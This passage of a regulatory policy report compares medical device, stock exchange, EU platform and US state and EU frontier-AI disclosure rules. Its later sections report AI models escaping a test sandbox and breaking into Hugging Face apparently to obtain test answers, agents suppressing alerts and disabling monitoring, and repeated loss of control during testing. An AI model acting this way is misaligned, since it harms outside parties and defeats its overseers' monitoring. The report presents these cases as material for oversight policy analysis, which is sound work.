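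The FDIC's crypto notices went furthest in this direction, although its 2022 letter looked milder than the chemicals law. The EPA has a deadline that it misses, a list of possible findings, and published figures that show how late it is. The FDIC had none of these for the banks it asked to pause. A bank could not sensibly ignore a request from the agency that examines it, and had no final decision to appeal.

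Approval by default is an obvious remedy, but reviewers who cannot finish in time may object to the remaining filings, or ask a question on day 89 of a 90-day review to gain more time. A drafter can make this harder by limiting how many times the clock may stop and requiring a specific reason for each objection. Reducing the number of filings that need a full decision also helps. The small-quantity exemption for chemicals does this by setting the same condition for every product in the category. A company that accepts the 10,000-kilogram cap gets a shorter review, and the cap limits the damage if the reviewers miss something.

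## Changes, incidents and missed filings after launch

A filing describes a product as it was when the firm filed. Within a year, the custody bank might replace its wallet software, lose coins to a thief, or start lending customers' coins without telling anyone. American regulators have long dealt with changes to medical devices, which manufacturers often alter.

### Clearance by likeness

Most new medical devices reach American patients through a filing called a 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must send it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before offering the device for sale. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the filing must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market (the "predicate"). The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology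 differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this.

The official name is "premarket notification", but the maker may not sell the device until the FDA sends a letter clearing it. The agency usually decides within 90 days, and if it doesn't respond, the device remains uncleared. If the FDA finds that a device is not equivalent, the maker can try again with new data or apply for premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices such as pacemakers, which requires proof of safety and effectiveness.

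Comparing a new product with a predicate saves everyone work, but the standard can drift. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes *predicate creep*, in which each device differs slightly from the last, perhaps in material or power source, until the newest has little in common with the first. Researchers have blamed predicate creep for the clearance of metal-on-metal hip implants and some surgical meshes. New York's crypto rule avoids the problem by comparing each change with the firm's original application.

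### When a change needs a new filing

A maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets that test, and the FDA recommends writing down the reasons either way. The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* lists changes that may need a filing, including moving a device from hospital to home use, adding wireless communication and adding a new group of patients.

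For software, the maker has to consider whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, changes a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance. Calling the change a "bug fix" makes no difference. For example, a maker that corrects a spelling mistake on a heart monitor's screen can probably just record the change, but it probably has to file if it makes the alarm wait ten seconds longer before sounding.

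A maker cannot amend an existing 510(k) and must file a new one for each significant change, although some changes to its own device qualify for a shorter "Special 510(k)". This process suits a product that changes every few years, but a maker that retrains an AI model every month would always have several updates waiting for clearance. In Europe, a significant update can require a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost often leads makers to sell devices with an AI model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

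### Describing future updates in advance

In December 2022 Congress let device makers include a predetermined change control plan in a 510(k) (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*). Once the FDA has cleared the plan, changes consistent with it need no further notification.

The statute requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get an unfinished product cleared on the promise of a later improvement. It also bars other makers from using a version changed under the plan as a predicate unless the FDA has since cleared that version in a new filing, which limits predicate creep.

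The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI-based device should contain. The agency issued a new version in August 2025 with the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether the software will update itself or a person will install the update.
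- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand, and tell users about the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The 2024 text recommends that a plan include a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. One of its hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it detects nearly as many real emergencies as before. If a retrained model passes that test, the maker can install it without a new filing.

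In a second version of the example, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan included no method for testing predictions, so the maker must file before it advertises the new ability. AI developers face the same problem when a routine update gives a model an ability that nobody planned, as with the fine-tuned model that learned to break into a simulated network. A useful plan for such a model would have to require tests for new abilities as well as for the expected improvement.

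A maker must also follow its own protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. It needs a new filing even though the plan covered the retraining. If it installs the update without one, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order against its sale.

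The change control plan for Fibresolve shows what a protocol's tests can look like. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version, with the plan, in 2024. Researchers including staff of its maker, Imvaria, then added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

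The first version of the software detected 41.0% of the patients with the disease, and the second detected 44.6%. The share of patients without the disease who were correctly ruled out rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the plan required only that the new version be no more than ten percentage points worse. The plausible range for the change in detection was from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily.

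A ten-point margin is generous, and a version that missed a few more patients than the first could also have passed. To stop small losses adding up over repeated updates, Imvaria's plan also required both versions to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly rule out more than 80% of those without it. Fixed minimums like these are sensible in any plan that allows repeated updates. Imvaria tested both versions on the same patients, which makes the comparison fair. But if it keeps using those patients, it may start choosing updates that happen to work well on that group.

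Change control plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. A plan can cover only changes that the maker foresees when it files, and makers of the most innovative products often cannot foresee how their products will change. The European Union's proposed reform of its device rules would introduce similar plans, with the same limitation.

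### What recall studies found

Researchers have used recalls to judge whether 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to an earlier device, lets unsafe devices through. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined the FDA's list of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. These are now usually called Class I recalls and involve a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Of the 113 recalls, 80 (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance, according to the evidence review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*.

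Whether that 71% is high depends on what share of all devices were cleared. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed all 28,556 devices that reached the market by either route from 2008 to 2017, and counted recalls until the end of 2019. About 99% had 510(k) clearance. If cleared and approved devices were equally likely to be recalled, cleared devices would therefore account for about 99% of recalls.

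Dubin and colleagues found that makers recalled 10.7% of cleared devices and 27.1% of those with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.8% and 5.2%. After adjusting for time on the market, an approved device had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall. These results don't show that stricter review makes devices less safe, because the FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices and often watches them more closely afterwards. A fair test would send similar devices down both routes, which neither study could do.

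Comparisons among cleared devices are more informative about the predicate system. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44.1%) relied on a predicate that had itself had a Class I recall. The paper also found that devices descended from predicates with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one later as matched devices whose predicates had no such recall, with a plausible range of 3.6 to 11.4.

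A companion study covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, about 11% of which had a Class I or moderate-risk Class II recall. MedTech Dive reports that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. Two plausible explanations are that devices inherit design flaws from their predicates and that a maker who has found a fault in one product looks harder for it in the next.

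Eric Henry, a compliance adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, gave the industry's reply in an interview for Schmitt's *Expert* (2023), saying that a recall need not mean a product left the market, because routine corrections also count. He suggested looking only at Class I recalls, but added that even these can result from a later change to a predicate that was safe when the FDA cleared it. Maisel, in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, describes recalls as "surrogate markers" of reliability and notes that firms sometimes issue them when the chance of malfunction or injury is below 1%. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault, so a heavily used device with a careful maker may have more recalls than a worse device that few doctors use.

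Maisel's figures cover cleared devices recalled from 2003 to 2009. The FDA attributed 11.9% of those recalls to a change the maker had made to a specification, program, procedure or supplier. Special 510(k)s, the short filings for changes to a maker's own device, made up 34.2% of filings whose devices were recalled but 22.3% of the others. The gap is a reason to look carefully at short filings, though it doesn't show that the short form caused the faults.

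Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 43.4% of which came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share the paper cites for cleared devices generally. Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The study leaves out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so a company that quietly repaired a faulty model would look safer than one that reported the repair as a recall. This gap is worth fixing because of the number of devices involved. The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by June 2026, 96.2% of them through 510(k), according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled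 Medical Devices*.

### Quarterly reports and 24-hour notices

American stock exchanges report most system changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. The requirement comes from Regulation SCI ("systems compliance and integrity"), which also covers clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems. The SEC adopted it in 2014 after several expensive software failures, including Nasdaq's problems on Facebook's first day of trading in 2012. It had originally proposed 30 days' notice of every material change, but switched to quarterly reports after objections that this was too burdensome.

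Rule 1003 requires an exchange to report to the SEC within 30 days of the end of each quarter on the material changes it made in that quarter, those under way in the current one and those planned for the next. The exchange sets its own reasonable criteria for what counts as material. If it plans to replace its order-matching software in February 2027, the change should appear in the report due by 30 October 2026, about three months ahead. If it decides on a change in early November and makes it in December, the SEC may first read about it in January.

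Failures have much shorter deadlines, in Rule 1002. Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 13 October 2026 the responsible staff at an exchange have good reason to believe that an intruder has entered its trading system:

| When | What the exchange must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Notify the SEC. |
| By 10 a.m. on 14 October | Send a written notice with its best assessment so far. |
| Until it has resolved the problem | Keep the SEC updated. |
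| By 30 October, if it finishes its investigation on 23 October | Send a final report, due within five business days. |
| By 12 November, if the investigation is still open | Send an interim report, due 30 days after the intrusion. |

The reporting period starts when staff have "a reasonable basis to conclude" that an incident has happened, even if they haven't confirmed it, though an exchange can still dispute when its staff had enough evidence. By comparison, California's AI law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents.

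Exchanges may report minor disruptions and intrusions quarterly. In May 2024 a dispute over this exception led to a $10 million penalty for Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. An outside company had warned the group about a possible intrusion in April 2021, and the group's security staff found malicious code on a device used for remote access to its network. According to the SEC, the staff did not tell compliance officials at the group's exchanges for several days, and the group took four days to decide that the intrusion was minor. By then the deadline for the first notice had passed.

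The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. It said the attempt had failed and had not affected the markets. Two SEC commissioners thought the penalty excessive for a minor event. Their criticism of the amount is fair, but the case also shows why the initial deadline is so short. The regulator needs to hear about an intrusion before anyone knows whether it is minor.

### Launching without the required step

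Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company can also break the law by launching a feature without first assessing its risks. Article 34 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks such as illegal content and harm to minors every year, and also before they deploy any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. They don't have to wait for a regulator's response before launching, but the European Commission can demand the assessment and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

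In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme could be addictive, especially for children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme across the EU.

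TikTok expressed disappointment and said that under-18s could not use the rewards and that it limited how much users could earn each day from watching videos. Two days later it voluntarily suspended the programme. TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute. The Commission made this promise binding and closed the case on 5 August, 105 days after opening it. It imposed no fine and made no finding that TikTok had broken the law.

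The missing assessment made this case unusually quick. Proving that a rewards programme is addictive could take years of research, but the Commission could request a document and know within two days that it had not arrived. It could make that request only because it had noticed the launch. If the Act had required TikTok to submit the assessment by launch day, a missing document would have alerted officials without anyone having to notice the app first.

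The Grok case began after more visible harm. Around the start of 2026, users were asking Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 26 January the Commission opened proceedings over whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features in the EU. It is examining, among other things, whether X carried out a specific risk assessment of those features before deploying them and sent it to the Commission. It also widened an older case against X to cover the company's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

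X had already announced restrictions on 14 January, including technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In response to the proceedings, it referred to that statement, in which it declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. TikTok could switch off its rewards before most Europeans had heard of them, but X's restrictions came too late for the people whose altered images were already circulating.

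Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing them. The Commission opened the older X case in December 2023, and two years later it imposed the first fine in that case, of €120 million, over matters such as X's paid blue ticks and its advertising records. It could act sooner on Grok. When it opened the Grok case, it said that it could impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes to its service.

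## What California, New York and Illinois require of AI developers

The Digital Services Act applied to Grok because Grok was part of a large social network, but three American states have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later.

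All three states use the 10^26-operation threshold, despite its gaps, and apply most duties only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None requires developers to wait for an official's answer before releasing a model.

### What a developer publishes in California

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and comply with it. The framework covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

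In the framework, the developer explains how it decides whether a model is that dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risk from internal use. The law lists these topics but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer also explains how it judges whether it has "substantially modified" a model, which determines whether an update needs a new report.

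A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It could apparently loosen a safeguard on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July, as long as nothing it published on 2 June was misleading.

The developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

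A developer can publish the report when it releases the model, so it does not have to warn anyone outside the company beforehand. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, and neither does internal deployment.

### What a developer files in California

Large developers must send California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential and are not tied to a launch date.

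All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. The law recognises four:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

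The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, misleads the public about its compliance, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but they are not named in the penalty clause.

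### New York's final text

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was much stricter than California's law. According to the legislation tracker MultiState, it would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The privacy association IAPP reports that developers would have had to give the authorities their safety protocols, and that penalties could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

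Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law on the framework, the transparency report and the definition of a critical safety incident. It drops the ban on dangerous releases and limits penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

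New York remains stricter on incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or, as under the stock exchange rules, of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Late filers can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement registers the company and contains no information about particular models. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the act gives no grounds for refusing a statement.

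The filings go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also runs the state's virtual currency rules. A crypto exchange needs the department's written approval before it lends out customers' coins, whereas an AI developer can release a model that can break into computer networks after publishing a report about it.

The new office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It could perhaps use this power to ask for the transparency report some days before release. The section contains no express power to delay or block a model, and a court might be reluctant to infer one after the legislature removed its own ban.

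### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028.

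The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. Each year the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it also sends to the state.

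An auditor could find that a developer had fully followed its framework even if the framework was weak. The audit is also annual, so a model released in February might reach millions of people before an auditor checked whether the developer had tested it as promised.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
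| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report published by release day | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries that software can read |
| Company disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Every three months, or as the agency agrees |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
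| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Official answer needed before release | No | No | No |

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model on Monday 15 March 2027. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, its staff discover that the model, which they already use internally, has deceived them in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. The developer must tell New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and California by Tuesday 16 March, the day after the release. If the developer files its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter, the next one is due on 31 March. None of the three laws lets the state postpone the launch, though an attorney general could ask a court for an order under another law.

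Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers operate nationwide. The federal government may disrupt this standard, since an executive order of December 2025 discourages state regulation of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 53's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called it "outrageous" to discourage state regulation while Congress was passing none of its own. The laws could also face free-speech challenges like the one that xAI, the developer of Grok, has brought against a separate California disclosure law.

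### California's first year

Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and rated it "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

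*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only to models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such ability in this model. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

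The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's safety report. But a company that writes its own rule can also argue about what the rule meant. A bank that promises to act "promptly" can likewise argue with its regulator about what "promptly" means.

The incident rules faced a harder case in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting that environment to the outside and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

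According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The attack killed and injured nobody, and did not cause damage on the catastrophic scale. The only remaining reporting category covers models that deceive their developer, and KQED interprets that category's exception for tests as covering what OpenAI was doing. That interpretation is debatable because OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking inside the environment, not an escape from it. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have had to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

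New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the final RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. The original bill's definition was broader. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified under that definition.

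OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed breakouts of their own. In August OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, which it had supported only after Governor Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the change might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The proposal is also narrow. Another OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and that would probably not count if it exposed nobody's confidential information.

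On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance and did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum, as well as the company's profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

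The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned that number from the lawsuit, but cannot find out how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027.

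A later disclosure may come closer to the legal definition. In early October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively and outside a test, OpenAI may have had to file a report, but outsiders cannot check whether it filed one.

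### Is publication enough?

The best argument for relying on publication is that governments do not yet know what to require. In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late could leave people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can use in writing later laws. It does not delay releases, and it lets the state enforce promises that were previously voluntary.

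Some in the industry thought even this went too far. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the law made companies prepare for "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection is weaker now because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

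Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, says SB 53 requires a company, at minimum, to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can reduce its obligations further by weakening its plan. KQED cites an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development when approaching certain danger points. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them and its reasons.

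A report published on release day also comes too late to prevent harm from that release, which matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights. It does nothing about an attack during testing, before the report exists.

Audits address a different weakness, which is that readers have to take the company's word for what it did. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent assessors and a register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But auditors that depend on a few very large clients may hesitate to criticise them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

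Newsom's expert panel responded to this problem in the recommendations he released in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. The state would also set baseline standards, cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and require developers to report more kinds of incidents. Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Legislators can introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December.

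## What the European Union and China require before an AI model is released

Unlike the three American state laws, the European Union's AI Act requires a filing about a particular model before its release day, and the first notice can be due before training starts. China goes further and makes a company wait for official acceptance before it opens a generative AI service to the public.

### The two-week notice in Europe

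The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Notice can be due before the model passes the threshold because developers plan training and set aside computing power well in advance (*Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

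If a company decides on 4 January 2027 to use 3 × 10^25 operations for a training run that starts on 1 February, it must notify the Commission by 18 January. That is two weeks before training begins and probably months before the company has a product to sell.

The notice needs only enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The company can add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties apply until the Commission accepts these arguments. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

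The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or one that nobody has reported to it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This partly answers the objection that training compute is a poor guide to capability, though someone has to notice the model first. A company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed.

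This is a bare notice, so the company can train and release the model without waiting for a reply.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the models and the hardware they run on against theft and misuse. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation among the systemic risks.

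The article is short, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed in 2025. A company that follows the Code can use it as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to convince the Commission by other means.

The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

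The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires two main documents. One is a framework, which covers how the company manages risk across all its models. It must contain:

- the points during training and use at which the company will run extra tests, and why it chose them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, normally as measurable levels of capability, with at least one level that the model has not reached;
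- the safeguards the company would need at each level;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that passes the highest level any of its models has reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead; and
- who is responsible for each part of the process, and how the company will update the framework.

The other document is a model report, which covers one model or a group of closely related ones. It must contain:

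- a description of the model, its training, its versions and its expected uses, including any use in building or testing other models;
- the principles the company wants the model to follow, and the standing instructions it gives the model;
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, how the company ran them, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
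- the safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures;
- any reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months; and
- anything about the model that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a much more efficient way of training.

The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is a good requirement, because a reviewer can see whether the model failed a hacking test for lack of skill or because its tools were broken. Five samples will rarely reveal unusual behaviour, though. If a model deceives its testers in 2% of runs, five samples will miss it about 90% of the time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more samples.

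The report also gives the conditions under which its justification would fail, so anyone with access to it can later check whether they have arisen. But the company still chooses its own risk levels, as in California. The main difference is that the AI Office sees both documents without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The company has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

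### When the documents arrive

A signatory must settle its framework within four weeks of the notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets access within five business days. The model report is due by the day of release. If the company in the example sends its notice on the last permitted day and releases the model on Monday 7 June 2027, its calendar looks like this (ignoring public holidays):

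| Latest date | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 18 January | The company notifies the Commission. |
| 15 February | The company settles its framework. |
| 22 February | The AI Office gets access to the framework. |
| 7 June | The company releases the model and gives the AI Office the model report. |
| 28 June | The company delivers the full report, if the AI Office has allowed a delay. |

The delay can last up to 15 business days. The AI Office must consider that the company is acting in good faith, and the company must promptly send an interim report. This report has to justify the release and describe any change in the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the test results. A company that published its model's weights on 7 June could therefore send the detailed evidence three weeks after people had started to copy the weights.

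The Code requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment, including the tests, before release, though the company can send its evidence late.

Updates follow similar rules. If efficient fine-tuning teaches a model to break into a simulated company network, as in the earlier example, its abilities have changed materially, so the developer must finish a new assessment and an updated report before releasing that version. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report. A version that is only more polite would probably not need a new assessment or report. A company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, their abilities have not changed or it will replace them within a month.

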